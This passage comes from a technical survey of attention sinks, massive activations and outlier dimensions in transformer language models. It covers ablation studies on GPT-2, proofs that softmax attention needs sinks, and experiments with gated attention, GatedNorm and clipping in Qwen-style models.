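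Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one part at a time. They used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code, and measured how much attention the second half of each text gave to the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to first position | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
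| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position signals at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Make keys ignore the three outlier dimensions | 0.367 | 65.2% |
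| Make keys ignore three random dimensions | 0.563 | 100.0% |

If the later tokens spread their attention evenly, the first position would receive about 0.034 of it. Swapping the processed signals reduces the sink to this level, while swapping the raw signals has almost no effect on it. The heads therefore depend on how the feed-forward block processes the first position. It hardly matters which word comes first, which fits the earlier finding that different first tokens have nearly the same hidden state in GPT-2's middle layers.

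The link between the sink and the outlier dimensions is weaker. Excluding all three dimensions from the key computation still leaves the first position with 65% of its original attention, more than ten times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. The circuit therefore explains only part of the sink, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute. These experiments measure only attention, so they do not show whether GPT-2 predicts text any worse without the sink.

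Other models form sinks without some of these parts. Many have no query biases, and researchers have also found sinks in models without feed-forward blocks or without position encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that models can learn to form sinks with whatever components they have. If so, a fix that targets one component of a trained GPT-2 may not work on a trained Llama, and a new architecture without that component may still form sinks through another circuit.

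### Heads that can be removed

After finding a sink, a researcher can look for heads that send nearly all their attention to it and contribute little. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) among the studies that found heads dominated by sink tokens that appear redundant. A strong sink alone does not prove that a head is inactive, because the sink's value vector might be large or the small amount of remaining attention might matter. The size of the head's output is a more direct measure of its activity, and removing the head tests whether the model needs it.

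The effect of removing a head also depends on the text. The LLaMA2-7B head that Guo and colleagues studied seems unnecessary if it is tested only on Wikipedia articles, but removing it harms the model's performance on code.

The roles of the attention and feed-forward blocks were easier to separate in their small one-layer model. Removing the attention block ruined only the copying of characters after triggers. Removing the feed-forward block did roughly the opposite, making ordinary predictions nearly random while leaving copying much better than chance.

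### How sinks and small value vectors reinforce each other

Guo and colleagues also tracked the one-layer model during training. It learned both tasks almost completely within the first 1,000 steps, and attention to the opening marker began to rise as copying improved. But the marker's logits kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking long after the errors had fallen close to zero.

They explain this as mutual reinforcement. When the head isn't needed, its output is

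$$o = a\,\beta + (1-a)\,\bar{v}$$

where $a$ is the attention on the marker, $\beta$ is the marker's value vector and $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of the other value vectors. The feed-forward block already predicts the next character well, so the head can only make things worse. If $\beta$ is harmless, training reduces the error by raising $a$. As $a$ approaches one, $\beta$ makes up almost the whole output, and training removes whatever part of it still disturbs the predictions.

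Guo and colleagues proved each half of this loop in a simplified model by holding the other half fixed. With $a$ near one, $\beta$ approaches a vector whose entries are all equal. In this model the head writes directly to the output scores, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so $\beta$ doesn't have to reach zero. If $\beta$ starts out random, its length shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{64}$, or 8, for a vocabulary of 64 characters.

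The loop requires the model to predict well without the head on some tokens. It also requires the model to need the other value vectors elsewhere, or training could shrink all of them. Both conditions seem realistic for large language models. In saved versions of OLMo-7B, the first token's value vector shrank during training, as the theory predicts, and the logits on the sink became nearly equal for all the other tokens. The GPT-2 circuit is one way to produce such equal logits, since $\Delta_1$ is the same for every query. The evidence from OLMo on whether the logits grow logarithmically was inconclusive.

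This loop connects sinks to small value vectors, but it does not explain massive activations, which the one-layer model lacked.

### What ablation cannot settle

Ablating a component, like the earlier zeroing of outlier dimensions, shows what the component does in the trained model but not why it formed during training. The outlier may have formed because the heads needed a sink, or something else, such as the optimiser, may have produced it and the heads then learned to use it.

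The GPT-2 study examined one finished model, in which the query biases already matched the outlier dimensions. Its authors acknowledge that they therefore could not tell which developed first or whether the sink was useful. Retraining models with altered parts is one way to investigate such questions. Two papers from 2026 instead approached the origin of sinks mathematically.

### A task that requires a sink

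Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink to perform a simple version of what LLaMA2-7B's code head appears to do. In this task, each input starts with a marker and contains one trigger token, while the other tokens carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero.

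The proof is by contradiction, for a single head. Suppose the head puts noticeable attention on a token with content at some ordinary position. The output there must be close to zero, so the value matrix must map that content to almost zero. But then the head could not output the same content at the trigger. The marker has no content, so its value vector can be zero without increasing the error. So if the worst-case error is small enough, then with high probability the head must put almost all its attention on the marker at every ordinary position.

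ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task perfectly without attending to the marker. Small trained models matched both results. On 1,000 test sequences of 16 tokens, softmax attention to the marker was close to one at ordinary positions, while ReLU attention to it stayed near zero.

The proof also covers other kinds of attention if the weights always sum to at least a fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight. Sigmoid attention with normalised weights meets both conditions, and Gu and colleagues found sinks with it. They found almost none when they removed the normalisation, which also removes the fixed minimum. Softmax-plus-one has no fixed minimum either, so the proof does not apply to it.

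With several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at one or more ordinary positions. It doesn't cover layers with several heads, which can avoid sinks at ordinary positions. For example, two heads could attend to the same tokens and produce opposite outputs that cancel. At the trigger, one of them could attend to the marker instead, leaving the other's average. The small multi-head softmax models still developed sinks, although one head in a four-layer model did not. Training evidently tends to produce sinks here even though cancellation would also work.

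The result supports the first step of the 2023 argument by showing that a head which must sometimes do nothing can need a sink. But it does not show that the model needs outliers, because the marker in this task has its own input dimension, with a value of just 1, and the head can create any logit gap by increasing its query and key weights.

### Why training might concentrate attention anyway

Training may also produce concentrated attention when a task does not require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified head that learns its logits and value vectors directly. The head had to produce an output in a fixed useful direction, which it could do equally well by spreading its attention evenly.

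Let $s_i$ be the attention on token $i$, $a_i$ its logit, and $u_i$ a measure of how strongly its value vector points in the useful direction. Up to positive factors shared by all tokens, training changes them at the rates

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} \propto s_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} \propto s_i$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the $u_i$, weighted by attention. A token with an above-average value gains attention, which makes its value grow faster, so it gains still more attention. Varre and colleagues proved that, with the logistic loss used in classification, one token eventually receives all the attention. With squared error, the gradient disappears sooner and attention becomes only partly concentrated.

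Sigmoid and ReLU attention did not show this effect, because their weights do not have to sum to a fixed total. In two-layer transformers trained on a copying task, attention functions with positive, normalised weights consistently produced more sinks than the alternatives. Attention was also more concentrated in a 7-billion-parameter softmax model than in a matched sigmoid one, but that comparison measured the share of attention on each head's most-attended token, which need not be a sink.

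The theory fits no-op heads less well. In the simplified head, the token that ends up with the most attention has the most useful value vector, and this vector keeps growing. Real sinks usually have small value vectors, and sinks readily formed on an extra key even when Gu and colleagues fixed its value vector at zero. The theory may explain why softmax attention tends to become concentrated, but mutual reinforcement better explains why the token receiving that attention contributes so little.

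Varre and colleagues suggest that the same process could create massive activations. Their evidence is a simulation in which one matrix supplies both the logits and the values, and some of its entries grow much larger than the rest. The simulated model has no normalisation or feed-forward block, so it cannot explain why an early feed-forward block writes the outlier in Llama and Qwen.

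## Gated attention in large models and the outliers it leaves, 2025 to 2026

The gates in the 2023 experiments worked well in small models but gave mixed results at 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested. In May 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities published tests of gates in much larger models, aiming mainly for better performance rather than easier quantisation. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 designs. Its first author, Zihan Qiu, also led the 2026 study that gave residual sinks their name.

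Most of the comparisons used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. Each feed-forward block contains 128 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only 8 of them, so about 2.5 billion parameters are active for any one token. Each version of the model trained on 400 billion tokens. The team also trained ordinary dense models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

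### Where the gate sits

Qiu and colleagues tried gates at five points in the attention block: on the queries, on the keys, on the value vectors, on each head's output, and on the block's final output. Gating each head's output worked best:

$$o_i' = \text{sigmoid}(W_g\, x_i) \odot o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised hidden state of the token that receives the information, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix with separate weights for each head.

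The 2023 gate is in the same place as the 2025 gate, but its simplest version uses only a slice of the hidden state and multiplies the head's whole output by one number. The 2025 gate uses the full hidden state and has a separate value for each of the 128 entries in a head's output, so it can shrink some entries and keep others. It adds 201 million parameters. A version with one value per head adds 1.6 million and achieved 88% of the improvement in perplexity.

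The table shows the main results. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest activation is the maximum in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8% | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Head output, one value per entry | 5.761 | 60.8% | 4.8% | 94 |
| Head output, one value per head | 5.792 | 60.1% | 7.3% | 98 |
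| Head output, same values for all heads | 5.801 | 60.1% | 30.1% | 286 |
| Value vectors | 5.820 | 59.2% | 29.7% | 125 |
| Head output, values limited to 0.5–1 | 5.900 | 60.1% | 45.1% | 892 |

The best gate cut the largest activation by 91% and perplexity by 4.4%. It also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.9% to 55.3%. The extra parameters alone do not explain the drop in perplexity, because adding the same 201 million parameters as more attention heads lowered it only to 5.953. Gates on the queries, the keys or the block's final output helped little, with perplexities between 5.98 and 6.02.

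The last row is the best evidence here for the no-op argument. Its gate cannot go below 0.5, so it can at most halve a head's output and cannot switch the head off. With this gate, the outliers and the sink remained almost as strong as in the ungated model.

The value gate reduced the largest activation to 125, although the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. This fits the earlier suggestion that very large outliers serve mainly to keep the sink's value vector small, which a value gate can do directly. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, found more direct evidence in models with 124 million parameters. Without a gate, the first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. With a value gate, the first token received slightly more attention, but its value vector had an ordinary length and the gate suppressed it instead.

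### Why performance improved

Gates could improve a model for reasons unrelated to no-ops. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to non-linearity and sparsity.

In each attention head, one matrix turns the hidden state into a value vector with 128 entries, and another maps the head's output back to the residual stream. With nothing non-linear between them, the two act as a single matrix of rank at most 128, which limits what the head can compute. A gate on the value vectors or on the head's output sits between the two matrices, so they no longer combine into one. A gate after the second matrix leaves them combined, which would explain why gating the final output had almost no effect.

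Qiu and colleagues also tested non-linearity without a gate by applying RMSNorm to each head's output. Perplexity fell to 5.847, which is about two-thirds of the improvement from the best gate. This gain is hard to explain through no-ops, because RMSNorm stretches small outputs to a standard length and so should make no-ops harder. The gate limited to values above 0.5 also achieved nearly half of the full gain while leaving the outliers in place. A large part of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than easier no-ops.

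The second reason, sparsity (most gate values are near zero), is much closer to the no-op argument. The best gate's values averaged 0.116, and models with higher gate values had worse perplexity. The gate also needs to depend on the current token, since a gate that didn't depend on the input helped less.

In the gated model, the gates reduced the average magnitude of the heads' outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, close to the level in the ungated model. Attention sinks apparently keep these outputs small in an ordinary model, as the gates do in a gated one. Qiu and colleagues draw the same comparison.

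Wang tried to measure two possible benefits of gating separately. "Abstention" is the ability of a head to output nothing, which is the no-op. "Noise filtering" is the ability to suppress irrelevant content in the value vectors that a head reads. Suppose each value vector $v_j$ has its own gate value $g_j$, computed from that vector. Wang splits the head's output into two factors:

$$o_i' = \Big(\sum_m a_{im}\, g_m\Big) \cdot \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\, g_j\, v_j}{\sum_m a_{im}\, g_m}$$

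The first factor is at most one and shrinks the whole output, as a no-op does. The second is a weighted average of the value vectors, with more weight on tokens whose gates are open.

To separate the benefits, Wang first gave the models a learned sink logit like the one in gpt-oss, which only lets heads abstain, and then added a value gate. At 10 million parameters, the sink logit lowered the loss by 0.0185 and the gate lowered it by a further 0.0036. At 124 million, the sink logit lowered it by 0.0052 and the gate by a further 0.0054. At 350 million, the sink logit lowered it by 0.0103 on average, but the results varied widely across the three pairs of runs (0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026), so the relative size of the two benefits is uncertain at that scale.

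To see whether the two mechanisms protect against noise differently, Wang also corrupted the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors in the trained models by adding content from unrelated texts. At a moderate level of corruption, loss rose by 0.110 in the ordinary 124-million-parameter model, 0.021 in the model with a sink logit, and 0.042 in the model with a gate based on each vector's length. The sink-logit model gave less attention to the corrupted vectors than the ordinary model did, but the gated model gave more, so its gate must have removed some of the noise. The test may be especially hard on the ordinary model, because a sink's value vector is short and was therefore probably corrupted.

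These results support the view that a gate's benefit has more than one source. They don't show how much each source contributes to the gain in the Qwen models, where the best gate acts after the head has mixed the value vectors. Such a gate can reduce particular entries of the mixture, but it cannot suppress one token's contribution while keeping another's.

### Faster training and longer texts

Gated models could also be trained at higher learning rates. In a 48-layer dense model trained on a trillion tokens, gating lowered perplexity from 7.363 to 7.101. When Qiu and colleagues raised the learning rate by half, training of the ungated model diverged, while the gated model's perplexity fell further, to 7.078. They narrowed the gated models' feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters the same. Gating helped much less in the 28-layer model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, lowering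 perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130.

"Gated Attention for Large Language Models" suggests that gating stabilises training because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. But the ungated model still had trouble converging at a high learning rate when the output of every block was limited to a magnitude of 300, or even 100, so large values in the residual stream cannot be the only cause of the instability.

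The gated and ungated models differed most on long texts. Both were trained for contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, and at that length they scored almost the same on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs (79.5 without the gate, 79.8 with it). The researchers then stretched the position encoding to reach 128,000 tokens without further training. At the new length, the ungated model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. The researchers suspect that attention sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding, but did not test this separately.

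### A check of the outliers

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, independently measured two of the Qwen team's released 1-billion-parameter models. On 16 passages of Wikipedia text, the largest activation was 17,536 in the model without a gate and 378 in the gated one. The value of 17,536 was on the first token, as we would expect of a massive activation.

They also trained their own models with 410 million parameters and tracked the outliers across 56 checkpoints. The largest activation, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320 in the model without a gate but never exceeded 69.4 in the gated model. The gated model also had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (28.0 compared with 29.5) and slightly higher average accuracy on eight tests.

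Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for this growth that involves the gradients. Many tokens attend to the sink, so the gradients from all of them accumulate on its value vector $v_s$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\,(g_t \odot \delta_t)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output of token $t$, and $g_t$ is that token's gate. Without a gate, every entry of $g_t$ is 1. In the ungated 410-million-parameter model, the first token's value vector received a gradient 25 times as large as the average for other tokens. In the gated model, the ratio was 5.7.

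The explanation builds on a proposal by Yihong Chen and Quanming Yao that massive activations are a response to this pressure. Normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the hidden state, so a token with a huge activation receives much smaller updates. This might explain why outliers grow far larger than attention logits require. The evidence is only suggestive, because the equation describes what a gate does when attention and the incoming gradients stay fixed, and training changes both.

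A much smaller pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), found a weaker effect. Gating cut the average largest hidden value from 74.9 to 36.2. In another model, replacing the plain sum of block outputs with a learned weighted selection cut it from 97.9 to 38.9. The size of outliers thus depends partly on how the residual stream combines block outputs, not only on what the heads can do.

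### Gates in released Qwen models

Alibaba quickly adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The published abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* confirms that Qwen3-Next uses the version applied to the heads' outputs. Alibaba Cloud credits the gate with helping to eliminate attention sinks and massive activations.

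In Qwen3-Next, only one layer in four uses gated softmax attention. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a compressed running summary of the text and has no softmax. Raschka's *gated attention* describes the same pattern in the later Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 15 softmax layers and 45 Gated DeltaNet layers. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the team kept this combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026 as a preview of Qwen4, changes the attention layers so that they read only selected parts of the context.

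The small number of softmax layers makes it difficult to tell how much the gate contributed to Qwen3-Next's low maximum activation of 38.5. In their 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues trained comparable models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens:

| Attention | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Softmax with gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| One softmax layer in four, rest linear | 1,800 | 1.926 |
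| One softmax layer in four, rest linear, with gate | 1,100 | 1.921 |
| Linear only | 510 | 1.933 |

Replacing most of the softmax layers reduced the maximum more than gating did. Either way, the remaining values were still large.

### How a large value rescales the others

The remaining outliers in these gated models are mainly residual sinks, which are large on nearly every token. Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss also have residual sinks, although neither has massive activations. The linear-attention model has residual sinks too, even though it has no softmax forcing attention weights to sum to one. Residual sinks therefore cannot be a direct result of heads having to put spare attention somewhere.

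Qiu and colleagues propose that they work through RMSNorm instead, by a process they call outlier-driven rescaling. Take a hidden state with 16 entries, of which 15 have magnitude 1. If the last entry is also 1, RMSNorm leaves everything unchanged. If the last entry is 7, the root mean square becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{15 \cdot 1^2 + 7^2}{16}} = 2$$

so the 15 ordinary entries come out at 0.5 and the outlier at 3.5. RMSNorm then multiplies each dimension by its learned gain. If the outlier's gain is 0.01 and the others are 1, the outlier comes out at only 0.035. Its main effect has been to halve everything else.

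Without a large outlier entry in the hidden state, RMSNorm would scale every token's ordinary features to the same overall length before applying the gains. A model can control how strongly each token's ordinary features enter the next block by varying the size of that entry. Gains of 0.5 could halve these features on every token, so an outlier is useful only if its size relative to them varies between tokens.

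Qiu and colleagues also prove a general version. Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole hidden state, let $\lambda$ be the vector of gains, and let the outlier's gain be at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain. The root mean square of the output is then at most

$$\|\lambda\|_\infty \sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, this limit falls as the outlier grows. In the example, $r$ is 7/8 and the limit is about 0.48.

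The trained gains fit this account. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention, dimension 304 was large on nearly all tokens. Most gains were close to 1, but those in dimension 304 consistently differed, and one was as low as 0.004. Similarly, an attention sink receives a large weight but has a small value vector.

### Clipping and dynamic tanh

If outliers help the model, preventing them should harm its performance. Qiu and colleagues first tried clipping, which caps every value in the residual stream at a fixed magnitude throughout training. They also replaced RMSNorm with dynamic tanh, $\gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$, so that an outlier in one dimension does not directly affect the others.

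The last column compares each model with the matching one that uses ordinary RMSNorm and no clipping.

| Model | Largest activation | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at 10 or 100 | – | diverged | – |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
| Dynamic tanh | 73 | 2.216 | +0.252 |
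| Dynamic tanh, gated attention | 32 | 2.041 | +0.084 |
| Dynamic tanh, gated attention, gate after each tanh | 53 | 1.969 | +0.018 |

The clipping results suggest that the two kinds of outlier differ greatly in importance. A model with ordinary attention could not train when its values were capped at 100. With gated attention, which gives heads another way to do nothing, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003.

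That small drop in performance is the evidence that residual sinks are useful, but it is not strong evidence. The paper gives only one result for each setting. In Wang's experiments, the benefit of a single change varied by more than 0.02 between runs, although those models were much smaller. Clipping at 10 may also cut off ordinary values unrelated to rescaling.

Dynamic tanh did much more harm, but part of this may come from the learning rate, because the plain version trained only at about a ninth of the rate used for the ordinary model. Owen and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy from dynamic tanh in their Llama model. Explicit gates recovered most of the lost performance, which is better evidence that the model had lost a way to rescale its features.

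Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the SiLU function in the SwiGLU feed-forward blocks with a plain sigmoid, which cannot exceed 1 and so makes huge outputs less likely. Without any gates on attention or normalisation, this cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. With both kinds of gate, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU, at 1.948 compared with 1.951. Part of SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore be that it produces outliers more easily.

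### A gate after normalisation

The second kind of gate is called GatedNorm. It gives the model a direct way to rescale the output $y$ of each RMSNorm:

$$y' = \text{sigmoid}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

The two matrices connect through a narrow layer of about 16 numbers, so the gates add 3.7 million parameters, or about 0.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model. The gates slow the model by about 5%.

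Adding GatedNorm to the model with gated attention reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. A version with a single gate value for the whole hidden state reduced the residual sinks about as well, but its loss was close to that of the model without GatedNorm. This supports the rescaling account, because rescaling requires only one number per token. It also suggests that the improvement in loss comes from finer control of individual dimensions rather than from removing the outliers.

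Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler change, PreAffine, which multiplies each dimension by a learned constant just before RMSNorm. With a constant of 7, an activation of 100 enters RMSNorm as 700, so the model can rescale its features with smaller values in the residual stream. In the 2-billion-parameter model, PreAffine reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, with a loss of 1.954.

They then tested both changes in the 24.6-billion-parameter model, which uses the Qwen3-Next layout and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The scores are averages over 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability. The 4-bit models store weights and activations in 4 bits. "Smoothing" is a common method that first shifts some of the activations' range into the weights.

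| Added to gated attention | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| PreAffine | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

GatedNorm scored highest in every format, but most of its lead existed before quantisation. Storing the model in 4 bits lowered the score by 1.4 points with GatedNorm and 1.8 without it. One mathematics test, which rose from 53.9 to 62.7, accounts for nearly two-fifths of the 16-bit gain.

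PreAffine reduced the largest activation in this model from 1,960 to 988, but quantisation degraded the model more than it did without PreAffine. The large values had moved from the residual stream into the normalisation step. A small maximum in one part of the network therefore does not guarantee that the model will quantise well.

In the version without either change, the outliers rose quickly during training and then slowly declined as the learning rate fell. This differs from the 2023 prediction that outliers keep growing as long as training continues. The prediction may still hold for massive activations, which gated attention had already suppressed in this model.

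### Does rescaling replace the no-op argument?

For massive activations, the rescaling account includes the no-op argument, much as the scaling factors of An and colleagues do. But the no-op argument also explains why a head would need scaling, because the head often has nothing useful to add. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why transformers need rescaling in general.

Rescaling offers an explanation for residual sinks, which the no-op argument does not explain. The 2026 paper also calls rescaling "essential" for training, which is harder to defend because the "Outlier Protected" block of He and colleagues had already matched an ordinary model's perplexity with far smaller outliers. That block limits the size of the signals in other ways, so training may need some such control, but it does not have to come from outliers.

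Rescaling also doesn't explain why the large value appears in a single dimension, because a strong signal spread over many dimensions would raise RMSNorm's denominator just as much. Having a separate learned gain for each dimension could favour a single dimension, because one small gain can then cancel the outlier afterwards. This explanation fits the OrthoAdam experiments of Kaul and colleagues, but not the outliers that He and colleagues found without any learned gains. The Adam optimiser is a more likely reason why those outliers are concentrated in a single dimension.

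## Sinks and outliers trained apart, 2026

In ordinary language models, attention sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, so researchers cannot tell from finished models whether either could exist alone. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), which covers models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, traced sinks to massive activations. In March 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They traced outliers to early feed-forward blocks and also trained about 40 models from scratch, changing one thing at a time.

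These models test two claims in the no-op argument. The necessity claim is that outliers appear only if heads need sinks in order to do nothing, so outliers without sinks would count against it. The sufficiency claim is that outliers always appear when softmax heads use sinks to do nothing, so sinks without outliers would count against it.

The standard model is a Llama-style transformer with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions, trained on web text. The paper reports 100 billion training tokens, but the listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion, so the true amount is uncertain. The model has a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. The paper gives one result per setting and doesn't estimate how much repeated runs would differ.

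### Outlier size under ordinary training settings

Some of the changes affected only the training settings, not the architecture:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate a quarter as high | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate twice as high | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate never lowered | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
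| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation even though fewer heads had sinks, while doubling the training halved it even though more heads did. The size of an outlier is therefore a poor guide to how many heads need to do nothing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that, because of normalisation, making an outlier larger barely changes the input to attention once it dominates the hidden state, which matches the earlier arithmetic.

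The result for longer training also conflicts with the fourth step of the 2023 argument, in which outliers keep growing as long as training continues. However, the result comes from comparing two finished models rather than two points in one run, so the outliers might have grown and then shrunk within each run.

A very large outlier might still be useful during training. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, considered what happens to a normalised hidden state when a training step changes the hidden state $x$ by a small amount $\delta$:

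$$\text{Norm}(x+\delta) - \text{Norm}(x) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the root mean square of $x$, and $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $x$. The same change turns a hidden state that is ten times larger a tenth as far, so the heads that attend to the sink token receive a more stable input from it. This result comes from a derivation rather than a measurement, but it adds to the earlier proposal that huge activations protect the sink token from large updates.

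All the models in the table have both sinks and outliers, so they cannot show whether either is necessary or sufficient for the other. They do show that ordinary settings can move the largest activation anywhere between 1,447 and 12,275. A fall from 3,818 to about 1,900 after an architectural change is therefore weak evidence of an effect, but a fall to 200 is much stronger evidence because it is well below that range.

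### Gates that depend on the input

The Qwen team had already removed most sinks and outliers with gates computed from the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated this and also tried gates that cannot respond to the context. One kind, a fixed gate, is a learned number that stays the same for every token after training. Other gates depended only on a token's position or embedding.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
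|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the hidden state, one value per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the hidden state, one value per entry | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the hidden state, one value for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one value per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Fixed, one value per entry | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| From the position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
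| From the token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The most useful comparison is between the two gates with one value per head. Both multiply a head's output by a learned number, but the fixed gate can only weaken the head equally for every token, while the other can switch it off for one token and leave it on for the next. The gate that varies by token cut the largest activation by 95%. With the fixed gate, the largest activation was within the range that ordinary training settings produce.

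When heads had another way to do nothing, the outliers mostly disappeared and perplexity stayed the same. This supports the claim that the outliers depend on how heads do nothing. The control also shows that not just any extra multiplication has this effect.

The gate computed from the token embedding reduced the sink ratio by about a third, much less than the two gates that use the hidden state and have separate values for each head. This also fits the no-op argument, because whether a head has anything to add often depends on both the current word and the words around it, and the token embedding contains information only about the current word.

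The gate shared by all heads can switch off the whole attention block but not individual heads, so we would expect many sinks to remain, and they did. But the largest activation fell to 316, about a sixth of that with the token-embedding gate, which had almost the same sink ratio. The Qwen team's shared gate had given a similar result. So outliers can shrink a great deal while many heads still use sinks, which the no-op argument alone does not predict.

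Shrinking the heads from 128 entries to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1% and the largest activation to 291, but raised perplexity to 11.3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that small heads have too few dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from other keys. A wide enough gap is still possible in principle, since a logit gap of 9.4 needs query and key entries of about 1.8 in a head with 8 entries, compared with 0.9 in a head with 128. Another possibility is that a small head writes so little to the residual stream that silencing it matters less. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

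### Sinks without outliers

Changing the normalisation had a different effect from adding gates. The table also shows what happened when the researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on every block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
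| Dynamic tanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward blocks reduced to one linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

An extra RMSNorm on a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. With 4,096 dimensions and a gain of one, no entry of the output can exceed 64. The model could still build up a larger value over several blocks or learn a larger gain, and its largest activation was 520, so it did at least one of these. Almost as many heads had sinks as before.

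The model that normalises the input only for queries and keys has a maximum activation of 92, below the usual threshold of 100 for massive activations, but its sink ratio is still 42.0%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this variant "Sandwich (QK)", which suggests that it also keeps the normalisation of block outputs. If so, two changes produced the drop from 3,818 to 92, and the output normalisation may account for most of it.

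They conclude that models create outliers mainly to influence queries and keys. But in this design the model also computes the values from an unnormalised hidden state, so an outlier can no longer help to keep the sink's value vector small and could even make it larger. The result therefore fits at least as well with the idea that very large outliers mainly serve to keep that vector small.

Further evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), which reports that suppressing massive activations weakens the sinks, but that removing the sink token's value vector brings the sinks back. On this account, sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with one another, and massive activations limit how much the sink token mixes with them. A model with another way to keep the sink token's value vector harmless can therefore have sinks without outliers.

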